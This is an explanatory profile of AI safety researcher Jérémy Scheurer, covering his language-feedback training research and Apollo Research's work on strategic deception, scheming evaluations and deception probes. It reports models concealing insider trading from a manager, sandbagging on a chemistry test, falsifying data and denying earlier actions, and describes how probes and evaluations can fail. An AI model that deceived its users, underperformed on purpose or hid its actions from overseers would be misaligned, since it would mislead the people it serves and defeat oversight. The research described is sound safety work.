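# Jérémy Scheurer's research on language feedback and strategic deception, and his MATS mentorship

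## Scheurer's path from human feedback to the study of deception

Jérémy Scheurer is an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether advanced AI systems deceive the people who build and use them. He previously worked on training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to continue text from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make them do what people want, so developers train them further on human judgements of their output. Scheurer studied a version of this second step in which people write comments on what the model got wrong. He then turned to the possibility that a model could learn only to appear corrected, which better feedback may not prevent. He has also supervised projects in MATS, a research programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors.

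### Career

Scheurer took a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich and then worked with Ethan Perez at FAR AI, a research organisation, on aligning language models with human preferences. FAR AI's profile page, *Jérémy Scheurer*, lists four of his papers from August 2022 to March 2023. Three of them concern language feedback, including imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which finetunes a model on improved versions of its own outputs. The earliest, *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, examines how models pick up a task from a few examples. It describes finetuning models on tasks extracted from tables on the internet. Narrow subsets of the tasks helped about as much as the full range, which the paper suggests is because the models were getting better at learning from examples in general and not just absorbing subject matter.

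The FAR AI page and MATS's mentor profile, *Jérémy Scheurer*, are both out of date. Both list him as a visiting researcher at New York University, although the MATS profile also lists him as a research scientist at Apollo. Apollo Research announced itself on 29 May 2023 with a starting team of eight, and named Scheurer as a research scientist who would join "in a few months". A job advertisement with a deadline of 31 October 2025, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, listed him on an evaluations team of eleven under Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. The company's team page, which carries an update from May 2026, now lists him as a Member of Technical Staff, the title of most of its researchers and engineers.

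His work there includes *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), which studies whether models do whatever they believe their grader will reward. According to the paper, he led the first phase of the project, built its test environments and training infrastructure, and ran one set of experiments. The subject is close to the human feedback research he started with.

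### Why Apollo began with deception

Apollo's founders chose to study deception because they believed that many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe include a stage where a model appears to share its makers' aims, does not, and hides this from its overseers. They argued that detecting this concealment would help researchers tell more reliably whether a safety method had worked, give lawmakers concrete failures to examine, and let developers learn before release that a model was misleading them.

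Apollo Research wrote that even with good tests for deception, the technical problem of alignment would still need solving. It wrote that the best case for such tests was that they turn a problem with one attempt into a problem with many. Developers who catch a deceptive model in the laboratory can work on it further, but they get no second try if it deceives them until it has real power.

Apollo planned to combine interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, with behavioural tests. For the tests, it planned to break deception down into parts and examine whether a model has goals, whether it can reason about how to achieve them, and whether it has situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Testing the parts was partly a safety measure. Some people had objected that such research might produce a dangerously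 deceptive model or public instructions for making one, and the founders thought the worry plausible. They compared their approach to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one.

This argument depends on whether detection can keep pace with the models. The founders expected that a sufficiently capable model would fool every behavioural test, and that evaluators would therefore eventually need access to its internals. They also promised to say so publicly if their own tools proved inadequate.

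The plan has changed in the three years since. The 2025 job advertisement ruled out interpretability roles. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research calls evaluations its "second priority", behind research into how scheming arises in training, on the ground that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo has also moved closer to its founding ambition of auditing the large laboratories. Under an agreement it announced in November 2026 in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look at training and internal use as well as test results, and will have the right to publish the limits of their access.

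### Strategic deception, deceptive alignment and scheming

In ordinary speech, "deception" covers exaggeration, cheating and occasional lies, and a model might do any of these without posing a catastrophic risk. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) was an attempt to distinguish the dangerous kinds. Hobbhahn led the work. The core ideas came from discussions between Hobbhahn, Mikita Balesni, Scheurer and Dan Braun, with feedback from Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and Chris Akin. Scheurer and Hobbhahn made the figures.

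The team defined strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause false beliefs in someone in order to bring about some outcome. The attempt counts even if no one is deceived. Requiring an outcome excludes falsehoods without a purpose, such as those of a pathological liar who tells many people incoherent things. It also excludes a chatbot that flatters its users because its training data were full of flattery, unless there is evidence that the flattery serves some goal. The team treated strategic deception as a matter of degree, so that more consistent and better planned deception is more strategic. They adapted the wording from two earlier definitions and dropped the word "intentionally" from one of them, because they thought it easier in practice to establish what a deception is for than whether the deceiver intends it.

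An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its designers intended or would endorse, and deceptively aligned when it uses strategic deception to pursue such misaligned goals. A deceptively aligned model typically behaves well when it thinks someone is watching and badly when it thinks nobody is. Earlier writers, above all Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, had defined misalignment relative to the training objective. Apollo defined it relative to the designers' goals because designers can change the training objective and continue to monitor and correct the model after training ends.

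A user asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Canada. One assistant doesn't understand how, so it goes to a price-comparison site, clicks on the first result containing the word "Canada", and buys a ticket from London to the United States on Air Canada. This is an honest mistake. A second assistant understands the request but wants the user to go to Germany. It books a flight there and reports that there were no seats to Canada, although there were. This is strategic deception, because the assistant gave the user a false belief in order to get a result. Both users end up with the wrong ticket, so an investigator can't distinguish the cases by the ticket alone. They differ in what each assistant understood and wanted.

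It is harder to say whether the second assistant is also deceptively aligned, and Apollo Research treats the story as an edge case. By the team's definitions, the answer depends on whether the preference for Germany is a lasting goal that the designers did not intend, which a single booking cannot establish. If the company behind the assistant had secretly instructed it to steer customers to Germany, the assistant would still be deceiving them, but Apollo would not call this deceptive alignment because the assistant would be doing what its designers wanted.

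The team considered a model deceptively aligned only if its deception was robust, meaning that it persisted when conditions changed. A model that stops deceiving once its instructions say to be honest has shown instances of deceptively aligned behaviour without being deceptively aligned. The team made an exception for changes that make the model think it is being observed, because a deceptively aligned model would also stop deceiving then. The rule is sensible but awkward to apply, since an instruction to be honest may itself suggest to a capable model that somebody is checking. If the model then behaves honestly, it may not be deceptively aligned, or it may be deceptively aligned and hiding it.

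"Scheming" has since become the usual name for the worry. Apollo's 2025 job advertisement treated it and deceptive alignment as a single phenomenon. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on joint work with Apollo, defines it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". In Apollo Research's current definition, from *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because people had used the word for so many things, Apollo narrows its question in that paper to whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. The assistant with a taste for Germany might count as a schemer in the broad sense, but would not in this narrower one.

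None of Apollo's definitions covers models that might mislead their overseers without being aware of it, a possibility raised by a commenter on *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* on the discussion forum LessWrong. A future system could sincerely believe that giving it power is the best way to carry out its designers' wishes. If that belief is false but helps such systems spread, the system would be dangerous without having lied, and a test for lying would presumably miss it.

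### Capability and propensity

An evaluation, or "eval", is a test of a model. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something, while a propensity evaluation tests whether it tends to do it. To test the booking assistant's capability, an evaluator might explicitly ask it to invent a convincing excuse for a wrong ticket. To test its propensity, the evaluator would give it an ordinary booking, with some reason to prefer the wrong destination, and see what it does unprompted.

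Capability tests and propensity tests support different conclusions. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model is capable of working out facts about its own deployment and reasoning its way around oversight. A model that fails these tests very probably could not scheme successfully even if it were inclined to, but passing them would not show whether it is inclined to. A propensity test does provide evidence about inclination, but only in the situations that somebody thought to stage.

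Even "able" can mean several things. A reader of *We need a science of evals*, an Apollo post of January 2024, distinguished three kinds of capability: what outsiders could get a model to do with present tools, what they could get it to do with better tools some years after its release, and what a scheming model could do if it tried. Deception also makes ability harder to tell apart from propensity. One of Apollo's examples of deceptive alignment is a model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities so that its designers will release it. Its low score could be mistaken for a lack of ability when it actually results from the model's propensity to deceive.

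### The case for a science of evaluations

By early 2024 AI companies had begun to tie release decisions to test results, through policies that set out levels of danger and the precautions each requires. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argues that the tests were not yet good enough for such decisions, and that testing was still "much more an art than a science". A decision not to release a model can cost a company a lot of money, and the company may challenge it in court, where evaluators would have to defend their methods.

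Much of the evidence was about wording. Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that small changes in prompt format could move the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported shifts of about 5 points from changes as small as relabelling the options from (A) to (1). If the aim is to learn the most that a model can do, any improvement in prompting could overturn the last negative result. Apollo's example was the late-2023 rivalry between Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini Ultra took the record with a new way of combining sampled answers, but GPT-4 was still ahead when both models used a plain majority vote over 32 answers. Within days, Microsoft published another prompting technique that gave GPT-4 the record.

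Apollo wanted the kind of assurance that aviation has. Early pilots were satisfied with getting off the ground. Informal norms followed from about 1920, and safety standards came to rest on statistics and detailed regulation only after about 1960. With a mature science of evaluations, researchers could say what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether a repeat run gives the same result, and how likely a bad outcome is in normal use.

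The aviation comparison drew the sharpest replies. One commenter on *We need a science of evals* observed that showing an upper limit on what a dangerous model does is far harder than showing that an aircraft meets a minimum standard. Another thought it was a mistake to seek proof that "no setup exists in which this model does X", arguing that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in and keep them there, and that a single alarming demonstration can change policy without any proof of absence. Apollo's side replied that demonstrations matter too, but that people will read "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as reassurance whatever the caveats, especially when a release depends on it. That seems right as a prediction of how companies and regulators behave, though it doesn't make proof of absence any easier to get.

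A friendlier response, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), applauded the initiative but raised the field's history and the risk of repeating existing work. Apollo had itself acknowledged older work on fairness and algorithmic auditing. The complaint also extended beyond people worried about scheming. A year later, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) made a similar case about AI products in general, arguing that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits do not together form an adequate system of testing.

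### Counting the compute

The post briefly suggested quantifying safety by reporting how much "optimization power" it took to make a model misbehave for the first time, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). A commenter objected that FLOP measure computation, and that optimization power, if it means anything, should be measured in bits. Another asked how many bits a good prompt needs compared with activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal signals while it runs.

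Scheurer answered with a fuller proposal, which he called unfinished. It starts with a classifier that can tell when the target model's output is bad, for instance toxic or deceptive. The tester then applies several methods of red teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour) to the same model. One might search for prompts, another might use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, and a third might steer activations. A count of prompts tried can't be usefully compared with a count of training steps, but every method uses compute. The tester picks the method that gets a bad output with the least compute and reports that the model is robust to Y FLOP of red teaming with method Z. Testers can then compare two models on one scale. The commenter who preferred bits granted that the number also has a practical meaning, since few people can afford the compute for a harmful act that takes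 10²⁵ FLOP to bring about.

Scheurer saw that cost alone was not enough to measure robustness. In an earlier red-teaming paper by Perez and colleagues, prompting had produced bad outputs less often than reinforcement learning, but the outputs were more varied. A method that keeps finding the same failure may teach a developer little, even if its cost is low, and he had not yet worked out how to include variety in the measure. The classifier is another weakness. It can be quite good at spotting toxic language, but strategic deception is harder to spot because it depends on what the model was trying to achieve. A lie that the classifier misses makes the model look more robust than it is.

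Scheurer conceded that nobody can know whether the best known method is the best possible. The tester reports the least compute that any known method needs to break the model, and the true minimum over all methods can only be equal or lower. If, hypothetically, reinforcement learning breaks a model after 10¹⁵ FLOP and a prompt search after 10¹³, the tester reports 10¹³. If someone found a method a year later that needed only 10¹¹, the published figure would turn out to have been a hundred times too high, even though the model had not changed. Scheurer wrote that the measure "would not guarantee us anything", but defended it as a good way to compare models in a messy world.

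## Training experiments: learning from written feedback

Scheurer's earlier work on language feedback was about removing the kinds of faults that red teaming finds in a finished model. He and his co-authors tried language feedback on summarising Reddit posts and writing short computer programs.

### What a comment adds to a comparison

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two outputs and picks the better one. Developers train a "reward model" to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Each choice carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person made it. Someone may prefer a summary because it is accurate, longer, or more polite. The team's post about their method, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, gives the example of an agent that runs to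 the right and reaches its goal. Approval alone doesn't tell the agent whether the person liked the direction it ran or the fact that it reached the goal, but written feedback can.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed their annotators on Reddit summaries. On average, a comparison took about 62 seconds, a comment 183 seconds, and writing an ideal summary from scratch 196 seconds. A comment therefore took about as long as three comparisons, and only 13 seconds less than writing the summary itself. For short summaries, at least, the case for comments has to be that a model learns more from them.

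### One round of ILF

Imitation learning from language feedback turns a comment into a training example. In an invented case, a Reddit user writes that her flatmate has moved out owing $600 in rent and wants her half of their deposit back. The user asks whether she can keep that half. A model's initial summary reads, "My flatmate moved out suddenly and I'm upset." An annotator comments that the summary leaves out the unpaid rent and the question about the deposit.

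A model then uses the post, the summary and the comment to write several refinements. One mentions the rent but not the deposit. Another reads, "Flatmate left owing $600 in rent. Can I keep her half of the deposit?"

To choose between them, the developers ask a model whether each new text incorporates the feedback on the old one, yes or no. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", divided by its combined probability for "Yes" and "No". Because the scores are sensitive to how the question is worded, Scheurer and colleagues averaged them over five versions of it. Suppose five refinements score 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81, and the one about the rent and the deposit gets the 0.81.

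The developers finetune the original model on the post paired with that refinement. They leave the comment and the first summary out of the training example, so the model learns to write the better summary on its first attempt and needs no comments once it is in use. The finetuned model can then write the initial summaries for another round.

### From a target distribution to the best refinement

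Scheurer and colleagues derived this procedure from an ideal distribution over outputs. For a context c, here the Reddit post, they defined the probability of an output x as

p*(x|c) ∝ exp(β R(x|c)),

where R measures quality and β sets how strongly the distribution favours the best outputs. At β = 0 every output is equally likely. Training should bring the model's own distribution, π(x|c), as close as possible to p*. The team measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising it here amounts to ordinary finetuning on examples drawn from p*.

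Nobody can draw examples from p* directly, because that would require scoring every possible summary. Importance sampling instead draws them from a more convenient "proposal" distribution, q, and weights each one by p*/q, so that outputs q produces too often count for less and those it produces too rarely count for more. In ILF, the proposal is the process of drafting, commenting and refining. The comments bring q closer to p*, so a small number of samples is more likely to include a good one.

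The weights require the value of q, and computing that would mean adding up every possible draft and comment. The team instead assumed that all the sampled refinements are equally likely under the proposal, on the ground that the human feedback is good. The weight of refinement i then depends only on the scores:

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ).

With the invented scores above, the best refinement, x*, gets 25% of the weight at β = 1, 79% at β = 10 and more than 99.9% at β = 50. As β → ∞, its weight approaches 100% and the loss for that post approaches −log π(x*|c). Minimising this loss is the same as finetuning on x*.

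The equal-likelihood assumption is implausible if taken literally, since a model is far more likely to produce some sentences than others. It does little harm here because, in the limit, the highest-scoring refinement gets all the weight whatever the values of q. The scoring model matters much more, because if it scores the wrong refinement highest, that refinement gets all the weight. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the journal paper that merged the team's summarisation and programming studies, describes the final objective as supervised learning on the best refinements, with language feedback as an easier way to obtain them.

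### The summarisation experiments

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had tried an earlier version with 100 comments they wrote themselves. From 20 refinements, they chose the one whose embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning) was closest to the comment's. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 51.0% of the time. With only 100 test posts, the standard error was 5 points.

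In both the 2022 and 2023 papers, the team first tested whether models could follow written feedback at all. The prompt gave a sentence containing up to ten insults and asked the model to remove up to three of them without changing anything else. In 2023, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), matched the target exactly 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2%. The team used only the largest models for summarisation, although even these usually failed the word-removal task.

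For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators. For each of 5,000 training posts, an annotator chose between two model-written summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Data collection and human evaluation cost $40,000. An OpenAI model finetuned to follow instructions wrote the initial summaries, refined them, and did the scoring. OpenAI did not let customers finetune that model, so the team finetuned the original GPT-3 instead.

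Evaluators ranked summaries of 698 test posts. The table shows how often they preferred each method's summary to the annotator's, with ties counting as half a win.

| Method, with 5,000 training posts | Main evaluation | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 finetuned on the initial summaries | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
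| GPT-3 finetuned with ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-following model with best-of-64 | above all finetuned models | 45.1% |
| ILF with best-of-64 | – | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues report that ILF outperformed finetuning on human summaries, by 2.4 points in the main evaluation and 0.6 in a separate one, where evaluators ranked the same summaries alongside different competitors. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is safer to say that the two methods performed about equally well. Even a tie is surprising, because evaluators much preferred the human summaries to the refinements. The team suggests that refinements are easier for GPT-3 to imitate because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

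Best-of-64 made a much larger difference. The team trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons, generated 64 summaries for each test post and kept the one the reward model rated highest. This takes more compute each time somebody uses the model, but best-of-64 with the instruction-following model beat ILF by 9 points, using comparisons that had taken a third as long to collect as the comments. Adding best-of-64 to ILF brought the win rate to 50.8%, level with the human summaries. The team concluded that a model learns different things about what people want from comments and from comparisons. That may be right, but they did not try best-of-64 on the model finetuned on human summaries. Without best-of-64, that model did about as well as ILF, so it might have gained as much.

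### How much did the comments help?

Scheurer and colleagues had people compare refinements with the initial summaries, before any finetuning, to separate the effect of the comments from the rest of the procedure. Evaluators preferred the refinement 59.4% of the time when the model revised its summary without a comment, 63.9% when it had a comment, and 69.1% when the refinement was also selected from five. The comments therefore added 4.5 points, roughly half of the 9.4 points above an even split that the model gained by revising without them.

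The model was more likely to fix a fault when it had seen a comment about it. Its refinements fixed the main fault named in the comment 49.6% of the time when it had seen the comment, and 57.4% with selection, compared with 30.8% when it had not seen the comment.

Choosing the longest refinement worked better than using the scoring model to select one. The scoring model's choice beat a randomly picked refinement 56.0% of the time, while the longest refinement did so 65.0% of the time. Most of the annotators' comments (77%) were about missing information, so longer summaries were often better. The embedding method from 2022 beat random selection 48.3% of the time, no better than chance.

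The larger study did not reproduce the success with 100 comments either. ILF with 100 comments won only 19.6% of the time, the same as finetuning on 100 initial summaries and worse than using the instruction-following model without finetuning. The 2022 experiment had several advantages. The authors wrote comments describing what a good summary should include, they judged the final summaries themselves, and the Reddit users' summaries were easier to beat. Evaluators preferred the new annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time.

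ILF also changed GPT-3 more than the other finetuning methods. The KL divergence from the original model was 1.10 nats (natural units of information) after ILF, 0.83 after finetuning on initial summaries and 0.55 after finetuning on human summaries. The team had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries would. They measured the divergence because Gao and colleagues had found in 2022 that models trained on comparisons are more likely to pick up undesirable behaviour the further they move from the original model. Nobody had established whether the same holds for models trained on written feedback. The larger change may also partly explain why ILF did better.

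ILF is meant to run for many rounds, but there is little evidence that more rounds help. The team ran up to three rounds of 100 comments each and compared the result with a model finetuned on the same number of first-round refinements. The ILF model won 49.4% of the time after two rounds and 50.9% after three, which is no improvement. A fresh copy of GPT-3 finetuned on the pooled refinements from all three rounds won 55.6% of the time. The team suspected that a model finetuned in successive rounds forgets what it learned earlier.

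### The programming experiment

Programs allow a cleaner test because a computer can check whether they work. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on 974 beginners' Python problems. They replaced the yes-or-no question with unit tests, which run a program and check its answers, and kept only refinements that passed.

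CodeGen-Mono failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the problems. For each of these, an annotator picked a faulty program, explained the fault and repaired it with as few edits as possible. One program should have added up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but added up the three smallest numbers of any kind. The annotator commented that it had to ignore zero and negatives. Each comment and repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. Chen and colleagues finetuned one copy of the model on 44 of the human repairs to teach it to act on comments. That copy then produced working repairs for 78 of 128 further problems, and they finetuned a second copy on those repairs.

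On 100 test problems, the chance that a single attempt passed every test rose from 26% to 36%. (The 2024 journal paper's abstract gives the rise as "from 22% to 36%" because its baseline is a model finetuned on the collection's official solutions, which had made CodeGen-Mono slightly worse.) Finetuning on the human repairs gave 33%. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the model on corrected versions of its own programs, which are closer to what it would normally write than the official solutions are.

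The quality of the comments mattered too. Before any finetuning, CodeGen-Mono produced a working repair within ten tries 13.8% of the time with the right comment and 4.0% of the time with a comment about a different problem. When an OpenAI model wrote both the comments and the repairs, the final pass rate was 25% at best. Its comments were sometimes irrelevant, and sometimes they only praised a program that didn't work ("Great job!"). Human comments covered more bugs, but the model was less likely to succeed when a comment raised several at once.

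### Whether comments make training safer

*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* also argues for the method on safety grounds. A model trained to maximise a reward may do so in any way that works, for instance by flattering its users. Written feedback lets people say how the output should change, which leaves the model less room to do this. ILF also uses supervised finetuning instead of reinforcement learning, which some alignment researchers think is safer, though the post leaves the question open. The summarisation and programming experiments measured the quality of the outputs and did not test these safety claims.

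The post concedes that ILF could not simply replace RLHF. A reward model can keep scoring new outputs without further human feedback, while ILF needs a new written comment on every output it improves. ILF also depends on people seeing what is wrong, and they cannot comment on a fault that the model successfully hides.

### What became of the idea

Later researchers still used written feedback, but by 2026 it typically came from another model or a failed program's error messages rather than from people. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) already had a model criticise and revise its own answers, and the ILF team regarded that method's first stage as one round of their own.

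Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, treat the 2023 method, ILF, as a special case of their own. ILF finetunes only on good revisions, so the model learns nothing from bad ones. Their method scores each revision against the average of the model's first attempts. If the model solves a problem in 30% of its first attempts, a correct revision counts as +0.7 and an incorrect one as −0.3, and training steers the model away from the incorrect one. In a second method, they also train the model to predict the written feedback.

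An 8-billion-parameter model reached 37% accuracy on a set of logic puzzles with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 80% and 88% with the two new methods. Feedback Descent, a 2025 method that uses comments to improve the text without changing the model, scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model. Finetuning only on correct revisions, as in ILF, also did worse than the new method of scoring revisions. The gains were much smaller in competition mathematics, from 53% to 55% and 57% on one test.

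Song and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether comments carry more than one bit of useful information. When they replaced each comment with a statement of only whether the answer was correct, their revision-based method did worse. This supports the original argument for language feedback, but the comments came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so the small model may have partly been learning the large model's knowledge of how to solve the problems.

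*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips the revision. The model writes a program, runs it and gets an error message such as "division by zero". The same model then rereads its program alongside the error message and recalculates how probable each piece of text is. Training makes the model less likely to write the pieces whose probability fell. On a competitive programming benchmark, this "self-distillation" reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

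The model is now its own teacher, which has drawbacks. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that nobody trains the teacher to interpret feedback, which limits what the student can learn from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes that such methods train the model to match its teacher rather than to optimise the reward itself. This means the student copies its teacher's mistake when the teacher misreads an error message.

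In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues raised a more damaging objection in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* They observed that the programming result came from testing the model on the same problems it had trained on, with some additional test cases. They reproduced the gain, then split the problems so that the model was tested only on ones it had never seen. Over 200 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning improved three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points on the unseen problems, while self-distillation made them worse by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

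The objection does not necessarily apply to methods that combine written feedback with a reward for correct answers. Song and colleagues use such a method, as does some of the work reviewed in *More Than a Score* (2026), which extends the approach to recommendation systems. But Song and colleagues' results show a milder version of the same pattern. Their gains were largest on tasks where the test closely resembled the training problems, and smaller in mathematics, where they trained on one collection of problems and tested on another.

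## Staged tests of deception in language-model agents

At Apollo, Scheurer turned from correcting faults people can see to testing whether a model will hide its actions from the people it works for. The tests use LLM agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions over several steps as well as write text. Evaluators invent a situation, give the agent a job and a reason to deceive someone, and record what it does.

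### The insider-trading demonstration

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran an early test of this kind in 2023, for *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. This account is based on later descriptions of the test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that managed a stock portfolio. The model was under pressure to do better and received an insider tip about a profitable trade. When it later reported to its manager, it sometimes concealed that it had used the tip. The critique lists this among reports of models deceiving people without being instructed to.

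Apollo built the test as a demonstration for the UK AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. In its first-year report, Apollo Research (2024) says that decision-makers at the summit saw it, that the BBC and Bloomberg covered it, and that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech. A workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

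Scheurer and his co-authors had studied a single example, so they called their result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in practice.

### Detectors inside the model

Researchers can easily catch a model lying about a trade when they wrote the scenario and planted the tip, but in ordinary use there may be nobody who knows the truth. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo tested whether a model's internal signals could be used to detect deception.

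They used linear probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the version called logistic regression, it turns the total into a probability of deception:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. An evaluator then picks a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

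The team trained its probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one training set, the model completed facts after being told to be honest or deceptive. In the other, it played characters who had a reason to lie. The team then tested the probes on situations outside the training sets, including the concealed insider trading from 2023 and deliberate underperformance on safety tests, known as sandbagging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception, but that the methods performed similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

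A probe that picks out deceptive responses may be responding to something that merely accompanies deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two of Apollo's probes on falsehoods that deceived nobody. The model answered sarcastically, played a game of giving only wrong answers, or recited an actor's line in which a student gives a teacher a made-up excuse. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these responses as deceptive. The false alarm rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the probe trained on role-play raised a false alarm 96% of the time, and the other probe did so 4% of the time.

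Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes might detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself. Gupta and colleagues limit their result to these probes and say others may do better. Every example in their stress tests was honest, so the figures don't measure how many real lies the probes would catch.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports figures on this for agents. Its best probe, for falsified information, had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case would score higher than a randomly chosen neutral one about 98% of the time. But at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. At the stricter threshold, a service handling 100,000 honest turns a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and still miss about four in five deceptive runs.

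Google's Gemini produced the deceptive runs, but the probe used the internal signals of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The probe therefore cannot have detected Gemini's intentions. It had learned to recognize falsification in the text of the transcripts, which is useful to an auditor but falls short of lie detection.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) returned to the insider-trading scenario with 149 prompts built from the original study's material. The internal features of two Llama models differed clearly depending on the response, whereas features labelled as deception had failed to prevent lying in another task. However, the researchers had sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or refused, so the differences may reflect rule-breaking rather than lying about it afterwards.

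### From one scenario to a set of tests

In December 2024, Scheurer and five colleagues published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a study of six leading models. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, several of the models could scheme when the evaluators strongly nudged them to pursue a goal.

Six months later, Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) reported that more capable models schemed more often and in more sophisticated ways, though the results varied a lot between tasks. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini schemed less often in these tests than its older o1.

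Apollo's assessment of GPT-4o in August 2024 still followed its founding plan of testing the parts of deception separately, with 14 tasks on self-awareness and on reasoning about other minds. GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions but poorly when it had to apply that reasoning as an agent, and Apollo concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Testing the parts is safer than testing the whole, but Apollo later reported, in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power for our in-context scheming evals*, that results on the parts were only a limited guide to whether a model would scheme in a full test.

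The results were supposed to support decisions about release. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which Scheurer co-wrote, sketched how a developer could build a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo's assessments for developers have since relied on two kinds of conclusion, one about what a model is capable of and the other about how its risk compares with that of older models. In November 2025 Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied its earlier actions, but was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the older models it was compared with, which is reassuring only to the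 extent that those models are safe.

### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo Research and OpenAI moved from measuring the behaviour to trying to remove it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They used staged tests to study a training method meant to stop models from covertly pursuing misaligned goals. According to Apollo's summary, the training can significantly reduce this behaviour but does not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the result.

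CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes an example from the two organisations' joint research in its guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A model taking a chemistry test came across a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it did too well, and it reasoned that it should get only some of the questions right. To distinguish deliberate underperformance from limited knowledge of chemistry, an evaluator has to read the model's reasoning or run the same test without the note.

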